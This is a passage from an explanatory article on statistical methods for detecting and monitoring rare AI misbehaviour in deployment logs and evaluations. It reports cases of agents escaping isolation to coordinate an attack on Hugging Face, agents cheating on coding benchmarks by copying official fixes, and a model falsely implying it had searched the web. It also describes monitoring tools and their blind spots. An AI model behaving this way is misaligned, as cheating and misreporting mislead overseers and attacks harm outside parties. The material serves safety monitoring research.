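Counting affected runs instead of actions changes the strength of the evidence as well as the rate. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Mythos 5 is more prone to such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 19 actions were independent and the models equally prone, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would occur about 0.2% of the time. If the analyst compares affected runs instead, nine of 43 against one of 35, that probability rises to 2%. Links between the nine runs would weaken the evidence further.

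The other incident involved far more agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from another such non-profit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined an OpenAI evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and about 700 of those joined one attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

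An analyst could report that 58% of the communicating agents joined the attack, or that at most 3.5% of all the agents did, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Neither figure is the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the second organisation's publication of the same report, adds that over 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly joined it, so whether an agent took part depended almost entirely on whether it was active on the board at the time.

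Someone estimating how often an evaluation like this one leads to a joint attack has one event in one evaluation, so the exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The 700 can be used to study how agents behave once others have begun an attack, but all of them saw the same board, so their behaviour might not carry over to another. The right number for deciding how many transcripts to investigate is 700.

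### An average that describes no week

Suppose the log with thirty events covers ten weeks of 100,000 conversations each. The model produces one event a week for the first five weeks, then five a week after an update. The pooled rate is 30 per million, which is wrong for every week in the log and 40% too low as a forecast for the eleventh week. The exact interval around the pooled rate, 20 to 43 per million, excludes the 50 per million that users now face.

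Counting the events by week shows the change. If the rate had been constant, each of the thirty events would have been equally likely to fall in either half of the log, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen only 0.03% of the time. An analyst who decided where to divide the log after seeing the weekly counts could have chosen any of nine points. Multiplying the probability by nine allows for that choice and gives 0.3%, which is still strong evidence of a change.

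Real deployments drift, as Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT traffic. Activity can also surge and subside within days. According to METR, the agents' messages began on the evening of 8 July, peaked on the 11th and fell sharply by the end of the 13th. A daily average over that period would hide both the peak and the lull. The number of agents at work explains part of the pattern, since new batches started on the 10th and 11th and many runs ended on the 12th. An analyst needs the number of items in each period, as well as the number of events, to separate drift in behaviour from growth in traffic.

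### A weekly alarm

A developer usually wants to know about a change before the log is complete. Suppose a behaviour normally produces ten events a week, and an alarm sounds in any week with 19 or more. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of a false alarm in any week is 0.7%. If the rate doubles, the alarm has a 62% chance of sounding each week, so detecting the change takes 1.6 weeks on average.

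If the developer uses this alarm on 20 behaviours every week for a year, the 1,040 looks will produce about seven false alarms even if nothing changes. Each behaviour has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in the year.

Overdispersion makes false alarms much more common. If the underlying rate varies by 30% from week to week around the same average, the chance of reaching a count of 19 in a week rises from 0.7% to 4%, and the 20 behaviours produce about 41 false alarms a year. A developer who gets that many would do better to fix the model of ordinary variation than to adjust the alarm.

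Looking repeatedly at a growing total also makes false findings more likely. Suppose an analyst tests all the data so far after each equal-sized batch and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level. If there is no real effect, the chance of a false finding is about 19% after ten looks and 32% after fifty.

### Correcting for the number of looks

The strictest remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm across all the looks. The Bonferroni method does this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of looks. Keeping the rate below 5% for the whole year limits each of the 1,040 looks to a false-alarm chance of 0.0048%, which raises the alarm threshold from 19 events to 25. The method works even if the behaviours rise and fall together. However, a doubling then triggers the alarm in only 16% of weeks, and the average wait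 grows from 1.6 weeks to 6.4.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarms for changes in a model's performance, and gives an example of how many real changes can be missed when false alarms are limited. With the family-wise error rate set at 5%, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the changes in one test, hardly more than the false-alarm rate it was allowed. Stricter thresholds could not have helped in another test, because performance in long dialogues began to decline at the first turn, leaving no normal period for comparison.

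Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the average share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance that any is. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst:

1. calculates, for each of the 20 behaviours, the chance of a count at least that high if nothing has changed (its p-value);
2. puts the p-values in order from smallest to largest;
3. compares the smallest with q/20, the next with 2q/20, and so on, where q is the permitted false discovery rate;
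4. finds the last p-value that is below its limit, and raises an alarm for that behaviour and all those before it.

Suppose four behaviours have 22, 20, 18 and 18 events in a week and the other 16 stay close to ten. The four p-values are 0.0007, 0.0035, 0.014 and 0.014. With q at 10%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so all four cause alarms. The Bonferroni method at 10% for that week would apply a limit of 0.005 to every behaviour and miss the last two.

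The procedure helps most when many behaviours change at once, as they might after a new model release. A behaviour that doubles alone has to reach 20 events to raise an alarm, which it does in 53% of weeks. If nothing changes, every alarm is false, and running the procedure weekly at 10% can still produce false alarms in about five weeks of the year. The guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or tend to rise together.

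### Letting small excesses accumulate

Both corrections judge each week separately, so they discard the information in several slightly high weeks in a row. A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps it. The analyst picks a reference value a little above the normal count and adds up the excess:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's count − reference value)

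The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a limit. With a reference value of 12 and a limit of 10, weekly counts of 14, 16, 15 and 17 give sums of 2, 6, 9 and 14. The alarm therefore sounds in the fourth week, although no single week reached 19 events. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay the alarm when the rate later rises.

For 20 behaviours that each normally produce ten events a week, the rules compare as follows. The waits are averages, and the figures for the higher CUSUM limit are approximate.

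| Rule | False alarms a year | Wait after a doubling | Wait after a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly count of 19 | 7.5 | 1.6 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 10 | 6.4 | 1.8 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| Weekly count of 25 | 0.05 | 6.4 weeks | 90 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 24 | 0.04 | 3.6 weeks | 8.6 weeks |

The CUSUM chart's advantage over a simple threshold is very large when false alarms have to be rare, especially for a moderate rise, but modest when the developer tolerates frequent false alarms. CUSUM is slower only for big jumps that one week's count would reveal. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), on systems of many interacting agents, states the general result that the detection delay grows at most in proportion to the limit.

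A reported average detection delay can leave out the changes that an alarm missed. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM charts to watch for growing unfairness in models that predict patients' medical risks. In one set of six runs, raising the alarm limit in two steps left the number of detected changes at four but lengthened the average delay from 1.25 monitoring windows to 5.25. In a larger set, higher limits also missed more changes, and the average delay excluded them.

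Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) measures how surprising several signals from an agent are compared with healthy runs, and runs CUSUM alarms on those measurements to catch failures while the agent is still working. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the standard charts do not account for how interactions with a model often depend on what came before. It also notes that after a real change, an analyst may have to rebuild the baseline before trusting further alarms.

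### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A CUSUM chart will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough, but an e-process can limit the chance of ever giving one. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 while nothing has changed, however the analyst decides when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) relies on Ville's inequality, under which the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If nothing has changed, an alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, even if the analyst checks every hour for a decade.

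The simplest e-process is a bet. The analyst starts with one unit of money and stakes it all each week on the rate having doubled from ten to 20. A week with X events multiplies the money by

2^X × e^(−10)

The multiplier is the probability of X events at the doubled rate divided by their probability at the normal rate. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. A week with 10 events multiplies the money by 0.046, and a week with 20 multiplies it by 48. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values from successive looks cannot be combined this way, because they no longer guarantee a limit on false alarms when earlier results influence when to stop.

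The alarm is slower when the change comes late. Five ordinary weeks with 10 events each reduce the money to about 0.0000002 of a unit. It then takes five weeks with 20 events each to set off the alarm, whereas one such week would have been enough at the start.

E-detectors avoid this by starting a new bet every week. One version tracks the most successful bet, like a CUSUM chart, and another adds all the bets together. But their guarantee is weaker, because an alarm threshold of 1/α ensures only that false alarms are at least 1/α weeks apart on average. An alarm set at 19 events goes off falsely once every 139 weeks on average. An e-detector that guarantees the same gap needs about 22 events to raise an alarm in the first week after a change, so it would catch a doubling of the event rate in that week 36% of the time instead of 62%.

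Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, extended e-detectors to streams of text and images, where the developer may not know what kind of change to expect. Their monitor estimates what is normal from a separate calibration set, uses past items to estimate how the stream has begun to differ, and bets that the next item will differ in the same way. Across three real datasets, including one from software that writes up medical appointments, monitors that updated their estimate of the change detected it faster than fixed monitors with the same rate of false alarms.

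Calibration sets of only 30 items were enough to control false alarms in those experiments. But if a behaviour has a rate of 3 per 100,000, a set that small would contain no examples of it 99.9% of the time, so it would be too small to show how common the behaviour normally is. The theory also assumes that observations are independent, so repeated requests from one user could raise an alarm even if the model hasn't changed.

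Other recent work uses e-processes where stopping early saves effort. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* describes a method that lets an auditor choose each test based on earlier results and stop when the evidence is sufficient. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) describes a method that checks text for a hidden statistical mark left by the model that wrote it, and can stop after any number of words.

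### Bursts in time, and very small counts

A weekly chart of thirty events in a year is nearly empty, but the events may still bunch together. If they are spread at random, the chance that five or more fall in one particular week is about 1 in 4,000. An analyst who searched the whole year could have found such a burst in any of 52 calendar weeks, which raises the chance to 1.3%. Counting every seven-day window, whatever day it starts on, raises it to about 5%.

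A scan statistic makes this last comparison. The analyst slides a window of fixed length along the log and records the largest number of events it contains. The analyst then repeats the search on many artificial logs with the same number of events placed at random times. If traffic varies, the random times should be drawn in proportion to it. In the example, five events in a window are borderline significant, and six would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time.

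Scanning works poorly for a slow rise. An analyst who tries several window lengths must scan the artificial logs with all of them too, which raises the number of events needed for an alarm. A significant burst may also come from one persistent user. Counting affected users instead of events in each window rules out that explanation, but it misses a failure that only one user has encountered.

Drug regulators have to find unusual combinations among very small counts. They collect reports of suspected side effects for thousands of drugs, and compare the number of reports for each drug and reaction, O, with the number E that would be expected if the two were unrelated. The ratio O/E is erratic when E is tiny. One report where 0.01 were expected gives a ratio of 100. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the World Health Organization's database of such reports, uses a method that pulls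 small counts towards 1:

shrunken ratio = (O + ½) / (E + ½)

An analyst of model logs could do the same for each combination of behaviour and language, or behaviour and model version.

| Events observed | Events expected | Plain ratio | Shrunken ratio | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 300 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.95 | 1.2 |

The analyst investigates combinations whose lower limit is above 1. This avoids investigating every combination with a single event, but still flags a modest doubling that is well supported. It does not control the overall number of false alarms, so an analyst who examines thousands of combinations should still expect some. As with all these methods, the analyst also needs a list of behaviours to count.

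With 0.01 events expected, the method raises no alarm until the third event. A developer can accept that delay for rude replies. For help with a weapon, the first confirmed event is reason enough to investigate, and the ratios are useful only for deciding what else to read.

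## Finding kinds of behaviour that nobody listed

An analyst can only count a behaviour that someone has named. The third premise of the rule of three is that the behaviour was named before anyone read the log. Developers usually build their lists of behaviours to count from the failures of earlier models, but a new model may fail in a way that nobody has described.

Graders can overlook such a failure even when shown it directly. In SWE-bench, agents are given known faults to fix in real software. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes agents that ran "git log", which lists a project's past changes, and copied the official fix from the output. The researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and identified the cheating only after the researchers explained the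 trick.

### What a search for anything new can conclude

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of one named behaviour. An analyst who reads a log looking for anything new and notices nothing can't claim the same bound for every possible behaviour. A single unfamiliar failure can easily look like an ordinary slip, so a new kind may have to occur several times before anyone sees a pattern. There may also be many unlisted kinds, each with its own chance of being missed.

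Finding a new kind of behaviour doesn't reliably show how common it is. Suppose 100 unlisted kinds each occur five times per log on average, and a reader notices a kind only if it occurs at least ten times. In a given log, about three of the 100 will reach ten by luck, and each will look at least twice as common as it is. The analyst needs fresh items to estimate the rates of these kinds.

Williams and colleagues first audit simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They then write a fixed grader prompt for each kind that interests them, measure its rate, and run the same prompt on real traffic after the model's release.

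### The smallest rate that an audit should catch

Before inspecting GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold". They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed a 5% chance in total that at least one kind above the threshold would occur too few times to be found.

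The threshold follows in three steps:

1. Divide the 5% equally among the ten kinds, as in the Bonferroni method, leaving 0.5% for each.
2. Find the expected number of occurrences, λ, at which the chance of seeing nine or fewer is 0.5%. In the Poisson approximation, this means solving e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005, which gives λ = 20.0.
3. Divide by the number of items. With about 700,000 conversations, 20.0/700,000 is 0.00286%, or 2.86 in 100,000.

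For a single named behaviour, the rule of three would give 0.43 in 100,000 from the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences, which raises the expected number from 3 to 15.7. Allowing for ten kinds of behaviour instead of one then raises it to 20.

The audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as predicted. Even if every assumption holds, this result does not rule out a new kind that occurs 28 times a day in a service that handles a million replies a day.

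The exact limit on the number of kinds matters little. With 100 kinds instead of ten, λ would be 23.7 and the threshold 3.4 in 100,000. But the result also depends on how finely the auditors divide misbehaviour into kinds. A behaviour with a rate of 5 in 100,000 is above the threshold, but if the auditors split it into five kinds with rates of 1 in 100,000 each, all five fall below it. Each would then occur seven times in the sample on average, with an 83% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Broad categories can also hide new behaviours. Williams and colleagues count a kind as new only if it fits none of their 20 existing categories, so an unfamiliar behaviour could be counted under a category such as "lying about tools".

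The calculation also treats the conversations as independent, which is reasonable for a random sample of heavy traffic. But the sample covered two weeks in March 2026, so the result applies only to that period.

The most doubtful assumption is perfect recall, meaning that the audit finds every kind of behaviour that occurs at least ten times. If a kind has to occur more often before the audit is sure to find it, the threshold for 700,000 items rises.

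| Occurrences needed for certain discovery | Expected number required | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |
| 30 | 46 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 128 | 18 |

Perhaps no number of occurrences guarantees that an audit will discover a kind of behaviour. A judge that labels "git log" as routine will probably still do so the hundredth time. If the audit found only half of the kinds that occurred ten times or more, it would miss a kind at that threshold about half the time. A larger sample would help only if the audit got better at recognising a kind as examples accumulated.

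The evidence for the audit's recall is one retrospective success. The researchers ran the audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, and it found calculator hacking, in which the model used a browser tool for arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

Auditors could measure recall, the share of kinds of misbehaviour that their method finds, by planting invented kinds in a log, with ten examples of each. They would have to plant 59 kinds and find them all to show, with 95% confidence, that recall was above 95%. That result might still not hold for kinds that nobody has thought of, because somebody had to think of each planted kind.

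### Estimating how much remains unseen

A different approach is to estimate the probability that the next item will belong to a kind the analyst hasn't seen. Statisticians call this probability the unseen mass.

Suppose an analyst sorts 200 odd-looking replies into 11 kinds, which occur 90, 50, 30, 14, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size:

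3 / 200 = 1.5%

This works because we can remove any one reply and check whether its kind appears among the other 199. It does for 197 of the replies. The other three are the only examples of their kind, so each would have been a discovery. Since discoveries make up 3/200 of the sample, the next reply should have about a 3/200 chance of being one.

The analyst should therefore expect to read about 67 more odd-looking replies before finding a new kind. If one reply in 100 looks odd, the unseen kinds make up about 15 in 100,000 of all replies. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few replies. Its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. If the analyst had seen every kind at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but unseen kinds could still exist.

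*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method from ecology to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest, where each input is an insect and each kind of program behaviour is a species. In his main example, a species is a path that an input takes through the tested program's code. He ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on a widely used image-processing library.

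| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The time since the last discovery is an unreliable measure of how close a search is to finished. By that measure, the search would have seemed closer to finished after 12 hours than after 24. Böhme found that the measure can change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. A log analyst who stops because nothing new has turned up lately is relying on the same measure.

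No input had crashed the library. Böhme argues that any crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most the unseen mass, an estimated 7 in a million after 12 hours. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same argument. This limit is loose for crashes. Software can recognise crashes automatically, and if the inputs were independent, the rule of three would put the chance of a crash below 0.05 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for behaviour that no existing detector would recognise.

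AFL's inputs are not independent, because it keeps those that reached new paths and alters them further. A tester who follows up each successful attack on a model's safeguards changes the odds in much the same way, but an analyst who draws random items from a log does not. Despite this dependence, the estimates in Böhme's tests on six programs became more accurate as the fuzzer ran. Estimating how many species remain is harder. A standard formula, Chao1, adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen once and twice. For the image library, it gave a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. The second estimate was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths after a week.

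### Splitting and merging kinds

Böhme lets the tester choose what counts as a species, which affects the estimate. If the analyst with 200 unusual replies groups the three unique ones as "other", no kind has been seen only once, and the estimated unseen mass falls from 1.5% to zero. If the analyst instead divides the replies by topic and wording until each is its own kind, the estimate rises to 100%. The replies are the same in each case, but the estimates measure different things because the grouping determines how much a reply must differ from the others to count as new.

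The analyst therefore has to set the sorting rules before reading the replies, or the estimate can be almost any value. This is harder when a language model invents a label for each reply. If it labels one reply "false claim of a search" and another "pretended to look something up", it may count one kind of behaviour as two, each seen only once. Sorting errors also tend to inflate the estimate, since a misread reply often ends up in a kind of its own. In the example, each such error adds half a percentage point.

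### Comparing one group of agents with another

Good–Turing estimates how much is missing but doesn't help anyone find it. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to show reviewers where to look. They reasoned that misbehaviour is often concentrated in one model or one set of tasks, so the tool looks for actions that are more common in one group of agent runs than in others. It works as follows:

1. It splits each run into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
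2. A language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out names specific to the project.
3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and the tool arranges the actions on a two-dimensional map.
4. For each point on the map, the tool calculates how densely one group's actions are packed there and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
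5. It suggests an order for reading. It favours actions where that difference is large, and which are far from any already chosen, so that reviewers don't read the same thing repeatedly.

The researchers tried it on more than 63,000 actions from three sources. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software library, they compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models. On ImpossibleBench, which contains programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's actions with its actions on the original, solvable versions. On SWE-bench, they compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models.

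To measure the effort saved, they wrote strict rules for recognising clear misbehaviour, such as editing a test file. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read up to and including the first case. The figures are averages over ten trials.

| Test bed | Actions in target group | Share that were clear misbehaviour | Read in random order | Read with Hodoscope | Share of group read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
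| Commit0 | 940 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 | 0.11% |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 | 1.1% | 91 | 4 | 0.01% |
| SWE-bench | 4,006 | 3.3% | 29 | 3 | 0.08% |

Each trial used a random half of the actions, but the published shares appear to divide by the whole group, so the true shares are about twice as large, though still tiny. None of these behaviours was rare, however, and a reviewer reading at random would have found one within 100 actions. Finding a behaviour with a rate of 3 in 100,000 that way would take about 33,000 actions. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour found in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster, so their savings of 6 to 23 times may not apply to behaviours this rare.

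The Commit0 result was new. The benchmark's designers had left the original code in each project's history, and MiniMax-M2.5 was copying it. After they removed the history, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks, so those four models would have lost only two tasks each. That could be chance, or they may also have copied, but less often. The tool works less well when every group misbehaves, because it subtracts what the groups have in common.

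The comparison between groups made a large difference in only one test bed. Without it, reviewers who started with the most crowded parts of the map would have needed to review 62 actions instead of 4 on ImpossibleBench, but still only 1 on Commit0 and 4 on SWE-bench. The other two discoveries were of known cheating, although the researchers say they found the SWE-bench case blind.

Once reviewers have confirmed a new kind of behaviour, they can add it to a grader's instructions. Zhong and colleagues gave several language-model judges six examples of the cheating on ImpossibleBench. At a false-positive rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's sensitivity rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. Developers should therefore measure a grader's sensitivity again after adding a new behaviour to its instructions.

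### Clustering a whole log

Hodoscope's full method needs at least two groups to compare, but Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) sorts a single large collection of conversations by subject. Anthropic built it to study how people use Claude. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and description. Analysts can explore the groups without reading the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

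Clio can reveal behaviour that is visible only across a group of conversations, which even a grader with perfect sensitivity would miss when reading them one at a time. It found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff who investigated found a coordinated spam operation and banned the accounts.

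To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. In a log of a million conversations, that minimum would hide any behaviour rarer than 5 in 100,000. The thirty events in the running example would not appear, even if Clio put them all in one cluster.

Anthropic removes the minimum cluster size for safety investigations, whose results only a few authorised staff can see. Rare behaviour can still disappear into a larger cluster with a vague title. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio cannot prove that a pattern is absent, and that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In their main accuracy test, Clio assigned 94% of nearly 20,000 invented conversations to the right broad category, but this is little evidence of how well it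 handles unusual ones. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so counting clusters is a poor way to count kinds of behaviour for a Good–Turing estimate.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies with the system, as described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on the original announcement, *Clio* (2024). Annamalai and colleagues dispute that its safeguards are enough to protect users' private information. Stricter safeguards would probably make rare behaviour even harder for outside researchers to find.

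### Unusual items are often harmless

Most new things in a log are not failures. For example, Böhme's fuzzer found 5,392 paths through the image library in a week, and none of them crashed it.

Tamkin and colleagues found a cluster of conversations about the fighting statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. The conversations were full of weapons, attacks and damage, and Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged them although they were harmless. They were presumably a tiny share of Claude's traffic, so an analyst who treated every small, distinctive cluster as suspicious would have made the same mistake. The spam operation, by contrast, was a large cluster of ordinary-looking requests.

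Zhong and colleagues tested novelty directly by ranking each action by how poorly it fitted the clusters formed by the other groups. They gave the method an advantage by using the right answers to choose its settings. It reached the first misbehaviour after 4 actions on Commit0 and 20 on ImpossibleBench, but took 87 on SWE-bench, three times as many as reading at random. Many of the actions that were unlike anything in the other groups were merely odd.

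Someone therefore has to judge what a cluster contains, and a second measure can help choose which clusters to judge first. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. Clusters with many flags but low ratings, such as the one about Dungeons & Dragons, pointed to false positives, while those with few flags but high ratings pointed to missed events. The classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. If most conversations in both clusters broke the rules, the classifiers were about twice as sensitive to the first kind of content as to the second, although the two are similar,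 and a single overall figure for sensitivity would have been wrong for at least one of them.

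## What extreme-value theory says about tails

Event-counting methods reduce each item to a label, event or non-event. If the items are independent and share one rate, the number of items and the number of events give all the information the labels hold about that rate.

Scoring every item can provide more information than counting events. Suppose a grader rates the danger of each of 10,000 conversations on a continuous scale, and any score above 10 counts as an event. No conversation scores above 10, but 100 score above 2, ten above 4 and one above 6. The counts fall tenfold for every two points. If they keep falling at that rate, one conversation in 100,000 will score above 8, and one in a million above 10. That last estimate is 300 times lower than the upper bound from the rule of three.

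The estimate depends on the tail continuing at the same pace where there are no data. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes the ways a tail can continue. It can't be used to check whether the score is suitable, which requires a higher score to mean that an item is closer to being an event. That might be true of a classifier's confidence, the money an agent spends without permission, or an input's elicitation probability.

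### Two limit theorems

The central limit theorem describes averages, and the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does the same for maxima. It concerns the largest of n independent items from one distribution. Because the maximum usually grows with n, the theorem first shifts and rescales it by amounts that depend on n. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum then settles towards a limit, and that limit is not a single fixed value, it must have the form

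exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)]

apart from the choice of origin and unit. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). The shape parameter ξ separates three families.

| Limit form | Shape | Tail | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Weibull | ξ < 0 | Stops at an upper limit | Uniform, beta |
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | Falls roughly exponentially, or at least faster than any power | Exponential, gamma, normal, lognormal |
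| Fréchet | ξ > 0 | Falls like a power of the score | Pareto, Student's t, Cauchy |

Few forms are possible because the largest of 1,000 items is also the largest of ten maxima, each from a block of 100. A limiting distribution must therefore keep its shape when we take the largest of several draws from it, and only these three families do.

The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. Nearly all smooth textbook distributions have one, but a distribution with large jumps near its top does not.

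The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem is about every item above a high threshold u, instead of only the largest. It holds under the same conditions. As u rises, the amounts by which scores exceed it approach a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + x, given that score > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail. When ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

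This distribution is threshold-stable, which means that if it fits above u, it also fits above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Analysts rely on this when they extend a fitted curve beyond the data. They can also check the fit by raising the threshold, which should leave the estimate of ξ roughly unchanged.

### From a sample to a return level

Each theorem has its own procedure. In the block-maxima method, the analyst divides the log into equal blocks, keeps the highest score in each, and fits the limit form for maxima to those. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst:

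1. chooses a high threshold u;
2. records ζ, the share of items that score above it;
3. subtracts u from each of those scores and fits σ and ξ to the results, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the data most probable;
4. uses the fitted curve to estimate how often scores pass some much higher level.

Block maxima suit old flood records, which may contain only each year's highest water level, but they waste data when every score is available. If an analyst divides 10,000 conversations into 100 random blocks, about 37 blocks will contain none of the 100 highest scores, so the block maxima will leave out about 37 of those scores and include lower ones instead.

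The usual aim is a return level, the score that one item in m exceeds on average. (A "100-year flood" is a return level for years.) The share of items above a score x is ζ × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1/m and solving for x gives

return level = u + (σ/ξ)[(mζ)^ξ − 1]

which becomes u + σ log(mζ) when ξ is zero. In the opening example, u is 2, ζ is 0.01 and σ is 0.87. For one conversation in a million, log(mζ) is 9.2, and 0.87 × 9.2 gives the 8 points between 2 and 10.

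The shape has a very large effect over that distance. The table below keeps ζ at 0.01 and m at 1,000,000, and sets σ to 1. Its last column gives the rate at which scores exceed u + 9.2, the level that about one score in a million would exceed if ξ were zero.

| Shape ξ | Level that one item in a million exceeds | Items above u + 9.2, per million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | u + 4.2 | 0 |
| 0 | u + 9.2 | 1 |
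| 0.2 | u + 26.5 | 54 |

An analyst with 10,000 conversations would struggle to tell these rows apart. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026), a review of more than 40 methods, gives the large-sample variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ, which works out at (1 + ξ)² divided by the number of exceedances. With 100 exceedances and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, which covers every value of ξ in the table. Errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ, because a fit with too heavy a tail tends to have too small a scale. Even allowing for that, the range of levels narrows only to about u + 5 to u + 21.

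The same sample is therefore compatible both with an event that cannot happen and with one that happens about 50 times in a million. Even the higher rate is well below the 300 per million that the rule of three allows, so using the scores lowers the upper limit. But this lower limit depends on assuming that the generalized Pareto curve holds far beyond the highest score in the sample, which the rule of three does not require.

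More data reduce the uncertainty slowly. To know ξ to within 0.02, the analyst would need about 9,600 exceedances, which at the same threshold would take 960,000 conversations, nearly as many as in the deployment that the forecast was supposed to replace. The one-in-a-million level would then lie between about u + 8.4 and u + 10.1.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold u provides more exceedances from the same log, but the theorem only describes the limit as the threshold rises. If u is too low, the fit is biased because it includes ordinary items that don't follow the tail's shape. Raising u reduces this bias but can leave too few items to estimate that shape.

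The measurements of the River Nidd in northern England are a well-known example of how much the estimate of ξ can depend on the threshold. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, show that for these 154 measurements, low thresholds give a ξ of about 0.5 and high thresholds give about −0.5. An engineer could therefore conclude from the same data either that floods have a very heavy tail or that they have a firm upper limit.

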